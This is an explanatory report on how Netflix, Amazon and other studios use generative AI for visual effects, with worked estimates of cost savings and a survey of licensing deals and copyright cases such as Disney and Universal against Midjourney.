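Erwin's team passed its pictures through several programs, and he said professional results depended on "how you stack tools together". mxdwn's list includes Midjourney, which makes still images; Runway and Kling, which can turn stills into moving shots; and Magnific and Topaz, which enlarge and sharpen pictures. This combination suggests that the team generated small pictures and enlarged them afterwards. The artists also used standard software, such as Nuke for compositing.

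For the second season, Erwin used AI for battles, locations and environments that he said he couldn't afford to create physically. The Miami Herald reported that the team used 30 traditional and AI tools, expanded background crowds to thousands of people, and moved some filming from Greece to a Los Angeles stage with an LED wall. Vu Technologies (2025), a supplier to the production, said Runway's Gen-3 Alpha turned still images into video. Runway had introduced that model in mid-2024, more than a year before viewers saw the results in late 2025, so finished programmes are a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

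Erwin called the cost of the AI shots "minuscule" compared with that of traditional effects. Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of the second season, told the Miami Herald that each episode cost less than $5 million, while studios had assumed the show would need $12 million to $15 million. Those figures cover the whole budget, including actors and locations, and Thomas didn't say how much of the difference came from AI.

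Erwin declined to disclose the budget but said in Chattaway's newsletter that the whole first season cost less than one episode of some larger streaming shows. At just under $5 million each, that season's eight episodes would have cost nearly $40 million, far more than a $15 million episode. Either the first season was much cheaper than the second, or Erwin had in mind the few series that cost several times as much as the ones Thomas described.

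Erwin next used the technology in *Young Washington*, a film from Angel Studios and Wonder Project, neither of them a major studio, that opened in American cinemas on 3 July 2026. In one scene the young George Washington and a companion nearly drown in an icy river. Erwin considered the scene too dangerous even for stunt doubles. Hiru News reported that the crew built a 50-foot pool in Ireland, added artificial ice and filmed the actors in close-up, and that Erwin used AI tools to help generate the wider shots. The Economist describes the result as a raging torrent superimposed on a 50-foot trench.

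This division of the scene avoids some of the models' weaknesses. In the close-ups, where viewers are watching faces, the actors and at least some of the water are real. In a wide shot the actors are small and the river only has to look violent. Generated water is unpredictable, but that matters less when the director doesn't need a wave to break on cue. The accounts of the scene don't include a shot count or price.

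Some critics thought the film's AI images looked bad. Net FM's *George Washington Biopic Slammed for Reportedly Using AI by Viewers and Critics* describes complaints about the battle scenes and quotes Robert Kojder's review, which criticised "unmistakable, hideous generative AI". Viewers were judging by eye, so their complaints don't establish which battle shots were made with AI.

### What Netflix counted in its 300 titles

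Netflix has published only one company-wide figure. In its July 2026 letter, it wrote that "GenAI workflows have been used in roughly 300 of our titles" that year. The figure counts films and series, not shots, and includes every stage "from concept and pre-visualization through post and delivery", so a series whose designer generated a few costume ideas could count the same as *The American Experiment*.

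The company didn't define a generative AI workflow or say whether routine repairs, such as erasing a lamp post, qualify. It named only three titles as examples and didn't say how many shots or minutes were involved. It also didn't say how many titles it had in production overall, so we can't calculate what percentage the 300 represent. It is unclear whether all 300 had been released.

Netflix said that "the largest concentration of work" was in post-production. Film Stories points out that post-production can mean editing or colour grading as well as visual effects. The largest concentration could also be less than half of the work if the rest is spread over several other stages. On the earnings call, Sarandos said filmmakers were using the tools for set references, previsualisation, visual effects, sequence preparation and shot planning. All of these except visual effects are mainly ways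 of preparing a shot, and viewers may never see the pictures they produce.

The figure is good evidence that AI tools have become common on Netflix productions, but weak evidence of how many AI images viewers have seen. It also does not show a three-hundredfold increase since *El Eternauta*, which Netflix singled out in 2025 for a finished effects sequence, because the 2026 count includes titles with no such sequence.

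Netflix reported its next quarterly results in October 2026. *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026) covered the company's advertising forecast, layoffs and change of content chief. *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results* (Stout, 2026) discussed the shareholder letter and earnings call and what they might mean for production. Neither gave a new count of AI titles, so "roughly 300" remains the most recent figure in these accounts. That figure covers only the first half of the year and a couple of weeks of July.

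### From planning to the main action

Planning is the easiest use for a studio to adopt. Balakrishnan said that department heads around the world were using AI to design costumes and sets, test a scene's lighting before the shoot, and previsualise stunts. Only the crew sees these pictures, so it doesn't matter much if they are small or if a balcony moves between versions. Amazon also uses AI to map out scenes before filming, according to Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement*. Albert Cheng, who runs AI Studios at Amazon MGM Studios, said filmmakers could shoot something and "see near-final visuals the same day". A director who sees a convincing version that quickly may be able to reshoot the scene while the set is still standing.

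The next step is backgrounds, such as the stadium in *Brasil 70* and the crowds in *House of David*, which surround filmed actors. Viewers have little time to study any one face in the crowd, so they may miss a mistake in the back row that would ruin the shot if it were on Pelé's face. Mistakes are also harder to notice in establishing shots, which are usually brief and contain no close view of an actor.

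The collapse in *El Eternauta* and the river in *Young Washington* are more demanding because the audience is meant to look directly at the effect. The Goliath sequence is more demanding still, because AI helped create characters, settings and action that ran through a whole scene. AI may have done the same for the battles in *The American Experiment*, depending on how much of them a crew filmed.

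Studios haven't adopted these uses in a consistent order. Netflix's first acknowledged AI effects sequence was a building collapse, a year before it publicised its AI crowds. The filmmakers had run out of time and money, and would probably have lost the sequence otherwise. Balakrishnan gave the same reason for *Brasil 70*. Netflix's examples other than the documentary come from Argentina, Brazil and India, and Baillie told TheWrap that generative AI was especially useful in regional markets with smaller budgets. Tight budgets seem to have influenced where AI effects first appeared at least as much as technical difficulty did.

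None of the people who described these productions said that AI had replaced a leading actor's performance. Cheng told Axios that Amazon would "always use human writers, actors, directors", partly because it needs human contributions to protect its copyright. Outside the studios, Eline Van der Velden, who created the AI-generated actor Tilly Norwood, helped The Economist make a ten-second clip of British police arresting the character. The software took four minutes, though Van der Velden said a professional clip would need more takes. She estimated that shooting the scene on location would have taken half a day. The Economist reports that makers of Chinese micro-dramas, very short serials for phones, are increasingly using AI, in some cases instead of actors.

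Among the large companies, Netflix has acknowledged the widest use of AI, from costume design to finished effects. Amazon has released the series with the highest disclosed number of AI shots. Amazon's Cheng told Axios that "we can actually fit five movies into what we would typically spend on one", but he didn't name a film made for a fifth of the usual budget.

Much less public information is available about Disney, Universal, Sony, Warner Bros. and Paramount (the last two now belong to the same company). The Economist's August 2026 survey of AI in Hollywood identifies no finished effects shot from any of them. Universal's sister streaming service, Peacock, has an AI avatar of the television host Andy Cohen, but Axios describes it as a guide to programmes in the app, so it isn't a visual effect in a film or series.

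Three of the five studios have related cases. Marvel, which Disney owns, used AI-generated images in the opening titles of its 2023 series *Secret Invasion*. Sony released *Here* in American cinemas in 2024, using AI from the company Metaphysic to make Tom Hanks and Robin Wright look decades younger. This AI was used in the main action, but it altered the faces of actors who had given the performances themselves. In 2025 the Sphere, a venue in Las Vegas, showed an enlarged version of Warner's *The Wizard of Oz* in which Google's models had extended the original pictures. None of these is a new shot within the story made by a generative video model, of the kind Netflix and Amazon have described.

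In 2025 TheWrap named Marvel's *Daredevil: Born Again* among the coming series that would use Eyeline's technology, but it didn't say which of the company's services Marvel was buying. Some of them needn't involve generative AI, such as recording actors in three dimensions and reproducing real-world light on a stage, so the report doesn't show that the series would use generative AI.

Studios may also be using AI without announcing it. Peter Woodbridge, who wrote a book on AI and entertainment, told The Economist that many of them had a "don't ask, don't tell" approach. Before the release of *Stop! That! Train!*, an early reviewer wrote that some shots looked like AI and that the credits listed an effects company called Acme AI. Calls for a boycott followed, according to a Duke University article on AI in post-production, and the director, Adam Shankman, released a carefully worded statement.

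## How much money the tools save

A sequence can cost half or a tenth of the usual price without making the film much cheaper. The argument that generative AI will sharply cut the cost of filmmaking has four premises: visual effects take up a large share of budgets, AI models can do much of that work, they do it for far less money, and the studio gets the benefit. The first three determine the size of the saving:

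saving as a share of the budget = effects share × share of effects work affected × saving on that work

Suppose a $200 million film spends 25 per cent of its budget, or $50 million, on effects. If AI halves the cost of 40 per cent of that work, worth $20 million, the film saves $10 million, or 5 per cent of its budget (0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.05).

Some executives expect a much larger saving on the work itself. In *How AI could reinvent film and TV production*, a short article from late 2025, the consulting firm McKinsey reports that studio executives expect "as much as 80 to 90 percent efficiency gains" in visual effects and 3D asset creation. If that means 80 to 90 per cent off the cost, the film saves $16 million to $18 million, or 8 to 9 per cent of its budget. Even if AI did its part of the work for free, the film would save only 10 per cent, because that part accounts for a tenth of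 the budget. To save more, the studio would have to use AI on more of the effects or cut something else, such as filming.

### How much of a budget goes on effects

The 25 per cent in the example is the top of the range of 20 to 25 per cent that Hogg took from a market report in 2020. That report also covered animation and video games, so its range may not suit live-action films. Vitrina's *VFX Cost Guide 2026*, a marketing article from a company that helps producers find vendors, gives 20 to 40 per cent for "tentpoles", the studios' biggest releases. It puts the share at 63 per cent for *Avatar* and 67 per cent for the 2019 version of *The Lion King*, whose makers created nearly every image by computer.

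Actual budgets suggest a lower figure for ordinary films. In *How do film budgets change as they grow?*, the film researcher Stephen Follows compared 107 budgets, from tiny productions to studio blockbusters. All of post-production took between 7 and 13 per cent of the total. Follows didn't list visual effects separately, and some effects work may be in other categories because productions group their costs differently. His largest source was a producer of independent films, which tend to have fewer effects. If effects take only 5 per cent of a budget, the other assumptions in the example give a saving of 1 per cent of the budget, or $200,000 on a $20 million drama.

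Better averages would be hard to calculate because few budgets are public. According to *No-one knows how much movies cost to make anymore* (Follows, 2025), fewer than 4 per cent of films have any public budget data, and many of the published figures proved unreliable when tested. When a studio announces a percentage saving on effects, outsiders usually can't work out how much it reduces the film's total cost.

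### How much of the work AI can do, and at what price

The 40 per cent in the example is an assumption. Netflix and Amazon have talked about titles, minutes and shots, but not about the share of effects spending that AI affects. Shot counts are a poor substitute, because the AI shots in a series such as *House of David* probably include some that would have been unusually expensive to make by hand.

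AI has made the most obvious progress on small repairs. A former studio executive told McKinsey that "vanity fixes", the cosmetic retouching of actors, are a significant share of visual effects and are "now pretty easy to do with AI". On a drama whose effects are mostly repairs, AI might affect far more than 40 per cent of the work, but such a drama probably spends little on effects. A blockbuster spends a great deal, much of it on creatures and destruction that are harder to generate to a director's specification. Productions where AI can affect a larger share of the effects work therefore tend to spend less on effects.

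McKinsey's full report, *What AI could mean for film and TV production* (January 2026), estimates that some form of AI could be applied to about $10 billion of American spending on original films and series in 2030, roughly a fifth of the total. McKinsey calls this spending "addressable", which doesn't mean that studios will save it. If AI halved this spending, the industry would save $5 billion, or 10 per cent of the total. A cut of 5 to 10 per cent would save $0.5 billion to $1 billion, or 1 to 2 per cent of the total.

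The lower range may be closer to current experience. Executives told McKinsey that they saw potential for productivity gains of 5 to 10 per cent in specific uses that year, mostly in development and pre-production. Several said AI output was not yet good enough to cause much disruption. These answers describe early trials, so they don't directly contradict the 80 to 90 per cent in the earlier article, which was an expectation about effects and 3D work. But the gains would have to grow many times over to reach that level.

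"Efficiency gain" is also ambiguous. An 80 per cent gain could mean that a job takes 80 per cent less labour, so artists work five times as fast. It could also mean that artists finish 80 per cent more work in the same time, which cuts the labour cost of each shot by only 44 per cent (1 − 1/1.8), or by 47 per cent for a 90 per cent gain. On the second reading, the $200 million film saves about $9 million, slightly less than in the original example.

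Any percentage saving also depends on the price chosen for comparison. On Netflix's April 2025 earnings call, Sarandos said AI had let the makers of *Pedro Páramo* de-age its actors for a fraction of what de-aging cost on *The Irishman*, according to the technology news site The Stack. He added that the film's entire budget was about the same as the effects costs on *The Irishman*. But the earlier film needed new methods, so some of the difference may be the usual fall in price after a technique is first developed.

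A fairer comparison would use the cheapest conventional method available now. Suppose a London vendor would charge $20,000 for a shot, a Mumbai vendor would charge $12,000, and an AI version costs $10,000. The saving is 50 per cent compared with London but only 17 per cent compared with Mumbai. Conventional effects can also be cheap. *Godzilla Minus One*, which won the 2024 Academy Award for visual effects, had 610 effects shots and a budget of $15 million (Webb, 2025, *The Indie VFX Revolution Is in Full Swing*). Even if the producers had spent the whole budget on effects, the average shot would have cost less than $25,000.

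### Costs missing from the headline figures

The price of generating a clip is only part of the cost of a finished shot. An artist also has to prepare the inputs, look at each attempt and decide what to change. If each attempt takes ten minutes of the artist's time and one in 20 is usable, the shot needs more than three hours of work before cleanup starts.

Studios also pay for software licences, computing and legal review. According to Forrester's *Netflix Q3 2025 Earnings*, Netflix has published a risk assessment for productions that use generative AI, and wants creators to flag early any generated elements that the public would see. Staff have to spend time completing and reviewing the paperwork.

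These costs can make a large saving more modest. In the $200 million film, the affected work originally cost $20 million. Suppose the generated clips cost $2 million, so that the studio could claim a 90 per cent saving. Preparation, failed attempts and clean-up might add $5 million in artists' time, and licences, extra computing and lawyers another $1 million. The total would then be $8 million. The saving would be $12 million, which is 60 per cent of the original cost of the affected work and 6 per cent of the film's budget, instead of 90 and 9 per cent. These amounts are invented, because the studios that advertise savings haven't published such a breakdown. Some of their figures may already include these costs.

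Leaving out labour probably matters more than leaving out software. The consulting firm Deloitte predicted that the biggest film and television studios would spend less than 3 per cent of their production budgets on generative tools in 2025. On a $200 million film, that would be less than $6 million, and it would not all go on effects. *TrendMacro conversation with McKinsey partner Jamie Vickers* (Luskin, 2026), an investment research note, describes the tools as cheap compared with older technologies such as computer-generated imagery, which needed a lot of capital.

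A studio that develops or buys a private system has to recover that cost before it saves any money. Netflix reportedly paid up to $600 million in March 2026 for InterPositive, Ben Affleck's film technology company, according to Gerut. If InterPositive saved $10 million on each big film, Netflix would need 60 such films to recover the full $600 million.

### The forecasts

Published forecasts of savings range from about 5 per cent to 95 per cent, largely because they measure different things. Morgan Stanley's *How AI Benefits—and Threatens—the Entertainment Industry* (2025) estimates that major media companies could cut their programming expenses by around 10 per cent, and that costs for companies that produce films and television could fall by "as much as 30%". The forecast covers script writing, filming, editing and sound as well as visual effects.

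On the $200 million film, 30 per cent would be $60 million, more than the entire effects budget, so much of the saving would have to come from elsewhere. Benjamin Swinburne, who leads the bank's media research, expects AI to replace some physical production with digital work and reduce the need for reshoots. That could lower the film's total cost but raise the cost of its effects, because someone would have to digitally create the places where the crew no longer films.

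The consulting firm Bain & Company calculated that new production technology could save $30 million to $40 million and around 25 weeks of production. TheWrap's *AI Can Shave Millions From Film Production Costs Without Replacing Creatives* gives the saving as 15 to 20 per cent of a blockbuster's cost, which implies a budget of about $200 million. But Bain's estimate also covers LED walls and digital sets, and much of the saving comes from less travel and fewer, cheaper days of filming, so it can't be used as a forecast for generative video alone.

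James Cameron, the director of *Avatar*, spoke about the cost of effects-heavy films in 2025 on a podcast hosted by Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. Referring to films such as the *Dune* series and his own, he said "we've got to figure out how to cut the cost of that in half", as quoted in No Film School's *James Cameron Wants to Cut Blockbuster Budgets in Half*. This was an aim, though some headlines made it sound like a plan. He wanted to achieve it by doubling the speed at which artists complete a shot, and said it was not about laying off half the staff. Meta's page for the podcast, *Boz to the Future Episode 23*, includes his remarks about speed but not the 50 per cent target. It also lists him as a board member of Stability AI, a company that makes generative models.

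Cameron seems to have meant the cost of the whole film, but faster effects work alone wouldn't halve that. *Avatar: The Way of Water* had a reported budget of $460 million, according to TheWrap's *James Cameron Reveals What Makes Him Hopeful Yet ‘Queasy’ About AI*. If effects took 63 per cent of it, the share Vitrina gives for *Avatar*, halving their cost would save about $145 million, or just under a third of the budget. Doubling the artists' speed would probably save less, because it wouldn't halve rendering or equipment costs.

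Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation, predicted at a Bloomberg forum in Singapore on 9 November 2023 that within three years a world-class animated film would need 90 per cent less time or labour. Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%* reported the prediction, along with his recollection that an animated film used to take 500 artists five years. Bloomberg's report, republished as The Peninsula's *AI will cut cost of animated films by 90%, Jeff Katzenberg says* (2023), presented this as a prediction about cost, which is different because studios also have to pay for the voice cast and computing.

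Katzenberg's figures imply that an animated feature used to take 2,500 artist-years and would take 250 by November 2026. None of the productions that Netflix and Amazon have described in detail is an animated feature made with a tenth of the usual labour. In January 2026, a former media executive was still telling McKinsey what AI could do for animation once companies adopted it. The prediction seems to have been too early, at least for the large studios, although the first film produced mainly with 2026 tools might not be finished yet.

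The highest figure comes from Nikola Todorovic, co-founder of the toolmaker Flow Studio. *This AI tech founder wants to kill the $200m Movie*, an interview by Dean (2026), quotes him in its headline as saying "We can cut production costs by 95%". Amazon's Albert Cheng implied a cut of 80 per cent when he spoke of making five films for the price of one. If a film spends a quarter of its budget on effects, savings on effects alone could not reach either figure. Cuts of that size would mean doing without most of the sets, locations and crew, and probably paying the cast much less.

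### Shots that would otherwise have been cut

Some of the savings are on shots that the studio would not have paid for at the old price. Netflix told shareholders in July 2026 that, without generative AI, productions would "in some cases" have had to leave out key shots and sequences. On the earnings call the same day, Sarandos said this was true in "many of the cases", because the productions lacked the money or the time.

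Suppose a series has spent its effects budget when the director asks for a battle. A vendor quotes $1 million, which the production can't afford, so it pays $100,000 for an AI version. The producer can truthfully say the battle cost a tenth of the conventional price, but without AI the series would have skipped the battle and spent $100,000 less.

The production has still gained a battle. It would pay $100,000 for it but not $1 million, so the battle was presumably worth something between the two. The benefit is therefore less than $900,000, unless the producer thought the battle was worth the full price but couldn't raise the money. Either way, the benefit is extra output, so it belongs in an account of what audiences get for the studio's money, not in a total of costs avoided.

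The tenfold ratio for *El Eternauta* and the halved cost of the footage in *The American Experiment* may both include savings of this kind. A studio saves money only when it cuts something it had planned to pay for, such as a vendor's work, a trip abroad or a week of filming. *House of David* may have saved money this way by moving some filming from Greece to Los Angeles.

### Better-looking films, and more of them

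Saving money on each shot may not reduce a studio's total spending. One studio executive told McKinsey that when visual effects became cheaper in the past, "the movie doesn't get cheaper—it looks better because we reinvest savings into quality".

Television before generative AI fits this description. Cynthia Kanner of HBO told Hogg that a half-hour episode of the comedy *Silicon Valley* could have as many as 103 effects shots, and that technology had made effects easier to do. Adrian de Wet, an effects supervisor, had recently finished an eight-part series with more than 3,000 effects shots, although he said people wouldn't necessarily call it effects-driven. Mark Binke, a production executive at NBCUniversal, said that costs had escalated because producers could now attempt stories on that scale.

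If the price of a shot halves, a production that orders twice as many shots spends the same as before. If the price falls by 90 per cent, it would have to order ten times as many to spend the same. Large increases do happen; Erwin used about five times as many AI images in the second season of *House of David* as in the first.

To support the historical argument, McKinsey says that average blockbuster budgets rose 30 per cent over the past two decades, as computer-generated imagery raised expectations for the most expensive films. But American consumer prices rose by more than half over the same period, so unless McKinsey had already adjusted for inflation, the average blockbuster became cheaper to make in real terms. Budgets also depend on stars' fees, locations and how many effects-heavy films the studios choose to make.

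The pattern may differ between large and small productions. Vitrina's *VFX Budget Breakdown in 2026*, another marketing article, says that effects take a smaller share of mid-level budgets than they used to, while spending on tentpoles has gone up. It credits tax incentives and a wider choice of vendors as well as AI. The difference makes sense, because a producer with little money may be glad to finish the film for less, while a studio making a $200 million film may put any savings into better effects to compete with other films of that size.

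Sarandos has consistently favoured reinvesting the savings. When an analyst raised Cameron's target in April 2025, Sarandos answered that there was "an even bigger opportunity to make movies 10% better", as quoted in iPhone in Canada's *Netflix CEO Says AI Can Make Movies ‘10% Better’* (2025). In July 2026 a Morgan Stanley analyst asked whether AI could reduce the $20 billion Netflix spends on content each year. Sarandos said the savings "will likely be reinvested into more content on the service", according to the transcript of the call. Cheng told Axios that Amazon was doing the same, and that faster production was shortening the wait between seasons.

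Netflix's content spending has risen as its use of AI has spread. Gerut reported that the company spent $16.2 billion in 2024 and $17.1 billion in 2025, and could spend up to $20 billion in 2026. AI may still have saved money, because Netflix might otherwise have spent even more. A 5 per cent saving on a $20 billion budget would be $1 billion, which would be easy to miss within an increase of up to $2.9 billion. Netflix is also buying more live events, where generated crowds are of little use.

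For a shareholder, getting more programmes for the same money can be as good as spending less, if subscribers want the extra programmes. Sarandos indicated fairly clearly that AI will not reduce total spending on film and television, at least at Netflix.

### Who keeps the saving

When an outside vendor makes the effects for a fixed price, the vendor is the first to benefit from any savings. For example, a vendor might bid $100,000 for a group of shots and expect to spend $95,000. If AI cuts its costs to $60,000 after the studio has agreed the price, the vendor makes $40,000 instead of $5,000, and the studio saves nothing.

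That is unlikely to last, because rival vendors can license similar tools and the studio will ask several of them to bid for the next job. If competition brings the profit margin back to 5 per cent, the price falls to about $63,000, which saves the studio $37,000. The vendor makes about $3,000, less than it made before it had AI, and would need nearly 60 per cent more jobs of this kind to earn the same total profit as before.

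McKinsey expects something similar across the industry. It studied ten earlier innovations in production and distribution and found that most of the value of new production technology often went to distributors, meaning the studios, broadcasters and streamers that buy and release the work. Seven buyers account for 84 per cent of American content spending, and many producers compete to supply them. Buyers can also see production budgets, so producers can't easily hide savings. McKinsey adds that effects specialists may face growing pressure as routine tasks are automated. Vendors were already complaining of tighter budgets and shorter schedules in 2020, as Meg Guidon of Freefolk told Hogg that year.

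AI companies could take a share of the savings too. If one model becomes much better than the rest, its owner can charge more, but if several are about equally good, competition should keep prices low and benefit the buyers. McKinsey considers both outcomes possible. Some of the money could also go to famous actors and directors. Swinburne told Morgan Stanley that "top talent would probably get paid more" if studios had more to spend, and he expected budgets for sports rights to rise.

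Netflix can avoid part of this contest because it owns Eyeline. When Eyeline finds a cheaper way to make a shot, the saving stays inside the company, whatever price one division charges another. A studio that relies on outside vendors has to wait for the next round of bids to seek a lower price.

Tax credits reduce the studio's gain in either case. KPMG calculates that Britain's effects credit is worth 29.25 per cent of qualifying spending after tax. If AI cuts a film's British effects bill by £10 million, the British Treasury pays the production about £2.9 million less in tax relief, so the production's costs fall by only about £7.1 million.

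## How studios obtain the tools and how copyright limits them

Netflix owns the company that makes many of its AI effects. Other studios have hired their own AI staff or signed agreements with AI companies. Disney also tried licensing its characters to an AI company, to supply videos to the public rather than effects shots to the studio. However a studio gets its tools, it has to ask whether it will own the pictures a model makes and whether the model's developer had the right to use the training footage.

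### Buying and building

Netflix combined Scanline and Eyeline Studios under the Eyeline name in autumn 2025, three years after they joined the company. Scanline was 36 years old and had won a technical Academy Award for Flowline, its fluid simulation software. Eyeline Studios, founded in 2019, had led Netflix's generative work. The merger brought that research and a large staff of conventional effects artists into one business.

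Eyeline also works for Netflix's competitors. Scanline won an Emmy in 2025 for Disney's *Andor*, and Netflix's *Bringing the Best in VFX and Virtual Production Together as Eyeline* (2025) lists Marvel's *Daredevil: Born Again* among its upcoming projects. A rival studio can therefore hire Netflix's artists, but Netflix decides which of its tools they bring.

In March 2026, Netflix bought InterPositive, a software company founded by Ben Affleck. The Economist puts the price at almost $600 million, while the Los Angeles Times, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies*, reports half a billion dollars. Affleck said the company's tools could fix lighting and generate missing shots while leaving creative decisions to artists. Without such tools, an editor who lacks a shot of an actor's reaction might have to cut around the gap or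 pay for a reshoot. Netflix had owned InterPositive for only four months when it announced its count of 300 titles, so InterPositive's tools probably account for few of them.

Amazon has built much of its system internally. Albert Cheng's AI Studios unit works with Raf Soltanovich, who oversees technology for Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios, according to Axios. Amazon also has a reason to encourage other companies to use AI, because its cloud division rents computers to many of the big studios and video models need a lot of computing. The cloud division and MGM run a GenAI Creators' Fund to get film-makers to use the tools. Amazon MGM approved one project the fund supported, the animated series *Punky Duck*, in May 2026, but the director abandoned it two days later after receiving death threats, The Economist reported.

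Job advertisements give some idea of Disney's plans for AI. The Los Angeles Times collected hundreds of studio postings in late June 2026 and judged that more than one in ten were probably related to AI. Disney wanted researchers with doctorates to study computer graphics and AI for Pixar and Disney films. Industrial Light & Magic (ILM), the effects company Disney owns, wanted supervisors to explore machine learning and develop new ways of working. Amazon sought a senior executive to spread AI tools across its productions. Slashdot's excerpts also mention three Disney jobs in "content security", whose duties included assessing AI tools and protecting the company's rights.

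Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Sony advertised AI jobs too, but in marketing, distribution and audience analysis. An advertisement is evidence of a plan, but the company may never fill the job or use the results in a film. A studio that gets its AI effects from outside vendors doesn't need to hire people to build the tools, so these four could be using more AI than their postings suggest.

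### Partnering with AI companies

Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick* and *The Hunger Games*, tried to get a private video model without building one itself. In September 2024 it agreed to let Runway train the model on its library of more than 20,000 films and television titles. Lionsgate's film-makers would use the model for planning and post-production. Michael Burns, the studio's vice-chairman, told the Wall Street Journal that he expected it to save millions of dollars.

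A year later, TheWrap reported that the plan had run into trouble. A person familiar with the work told the site that Lionsgate's library was too small to build a model from, and that even Disney's would be too small. Lionsgate disputed the account and said its work with Runway was proceeding as expected.

The complaint about size is plausible. If the 20,000 titles average an hour and a half, they contain 30,000 hours of footage, or about three and a half years. Stability AI's researchers assembled 212 years of clips for Stable Video Diffusion, an early open model from 2023. After removing poor material, they kept about 50 years' worth, some 15 times the length of Lionsgate's library. Films are also a narrow sample of the world, with many close-ups of actors and comparatively few collapsing buildings.

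Runway could instead adapt a model it has already trained, which takes far less footage. One method for widening a model's colour range needed only 300 pairs of clips. But the adapted model would still depend on the original's training data. This would weaken the advantage of using a private library, which is that the studio holds the rights to it. TheWrap also reported doubts about whether owning a film entitles a studio to use the actors' likenesses in this way.

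AMC Networks, the cable company that made *The Walking Dead*, signed a narrower agreement with Runway in June 2025, covering marketing images and previsualisation. A general model can do both, and neither use puts generated images in a finished episode.

In June 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, invested about $75 million in the independent studio A24 as part of a research partnership to develop AI tools, giving A24 both money and technology. The Economist suggests that Google, whose Veo video models are popular in Hollywood, may be investing in such models partly to earn a return on its data centres. It is too early to judge the partnership by a finished film.

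### Disney's licence to OpenAI

Disney agreed in December 2025 to license hundreds of characters, including Mickey Mouse, to OpenAI for use in Sora, a publicly available video generator that makes short clips from typed prompts. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Midjourney Thinks Hollywood Should Fess Up About Using AI*.

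In mid-March 2026, PYMNTS's *Lights, Camera, Algorithm as AI Joins the Film Crew* (2026) still described the partnership as letting people use the characters in the future. Later that month, OpenAI shut Sora down and the deal collapsed. Disney said it was still open to using AI, provided it respected intellectual property and creators' rights, Gizmodo reported.

Disney had signed up to a product that its partner could close at any time. A studio takes the same risk when it makes effects with a rented model. A director may ask for changes months after the first version of a shot, and if the supplier has withdrawn the model by then, the artists can't regenerate the clip with one detail altered, so they have to start again on another model or repair the old clip by hand. An open model that a vendor runs on its own computers, or a model the studio owns, avoids this problem.

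### Who owns a generated shot

American copyright protects only work that a human has created. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested this rule by applying to register a picture, naming his AI system as its sole author. The US Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

Thaler's case settled little for film-makers, because he disclaimed any human contribution and every film has plenty. It left open the harder question of how much a person must do to count as an author. In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone, however many, don't give a user enough control to be the author of the result, at least with the models of the time. The office had already refused to register a prize-winning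 picture that Jason Allen made with Midjourney, although he said he had used at least 624 prompts. Allen sued over the refusal in 2024.

A person can still own the copyright in part of a generated picture. According to the US Copyright Office, someone who gives a model their own creative work, such as a drawing, owns whatever of it remains visible in the output. People can also own their changes to a generated picture and the way they select and arrange several of them. For example, in 2023 the office protected the text and layout of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book illustrated with Midjourney, but not the individual pictures.

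This favours changing a plate over generating a shot from text. In the collapse shot, the actor's performance, the camera move and the lighting come from people and are still visible after a model adds the falling building. The studio would own those parts and the compositor's contribution, but perhaps not the building. An establishing shot generated from a prompt might have no protection by itself, in which case a rival could copy it into another film.

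The film as a whole would still have copyright. The Copyright Office says that a film containing AI-generated effects or backgrounds qualifies even if the effects and backgrounds separately don't. Nobody could legally stream a copy of *El Eternauta* just because a model generated one of its buildings. A studio loses very little by not having copyright in crowds, dust and distant hillsides, because few people would want to copy them.

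A character needs its own copyright protection because a studio may sell it for decades through toys, sequels and theme parks. If a designer types a description of a monster and the film uses the model's image unchanged, the studio may have no claim against a toymaker who copies the monster. The studio can reduce that risk by having an artist draw the monster first and using the model only to animate it. Amazon's policy of involving people at every stage goes further than the Copyright Office requires for a film as a whole, but it makes sense for a company that wants to own every character and location separately.

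Studios also have to keep records of their AI use, because an applicant for copyright registration must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. American owners generally have to register a work before they can sue for infringement, and a court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Copyright Office to refuse it. A producer who hides the use of AI from the studio's lawyers could therefore weaken the studio's case against a pirate years later.

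### The suit against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. filed its own suit in September. A federal court in California has combined the cases. The studios argue that Midjourney copied their films to train its models and supplies subscribers with pictures of their characters. A filing reproduced on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World names Darth Vader, Spider-Man, the Minions and Shrek (*Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26f Report*, 2025).

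Most earlier suits against AI developers concentrated on training. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) points out that the studios put more weight on the output. A judge can compare a generated Darth Vader with the original without knowing anything about the model. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the complaint also argues that Midjourney could have kept the studios' films out of its training data and can control what subscribers ask for. The studios can use this argument if Midjourney replies that its subscribers made the picture.

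Midjourney's defence is fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco accepted the defence for training language models on books, although one excluded the pirated copies that the developer had kept as a library. In *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026), the copyright lawyer James Lorin Silverberg said the defence had succeeded partly because the owners hadn't proved harm to their market.

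The studios may find it easier to prove harm. The writers who sued over pirated books didn't claim that the model gave users copies of their work, while the studios can show the court pictures as evidence that Midjourney does. Disney's agreement with OpenAI also helps them, even though it failed, because it shows that an AI company was willing to take a licence for the kind of use Midjourney makes without one.

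By mid-October 2026, the court had not ruled on fair use and was still settling what each side had to hand over. On 29 September, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and video used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. The copy must include captions and other data stored with the pictures. A named person must swear that Midjourney left nothing out, and the studios can question that person under oath. Previously, the studios had to infer what was in the training data largely from the model's output. With the full copy, their experts can search for particular films.

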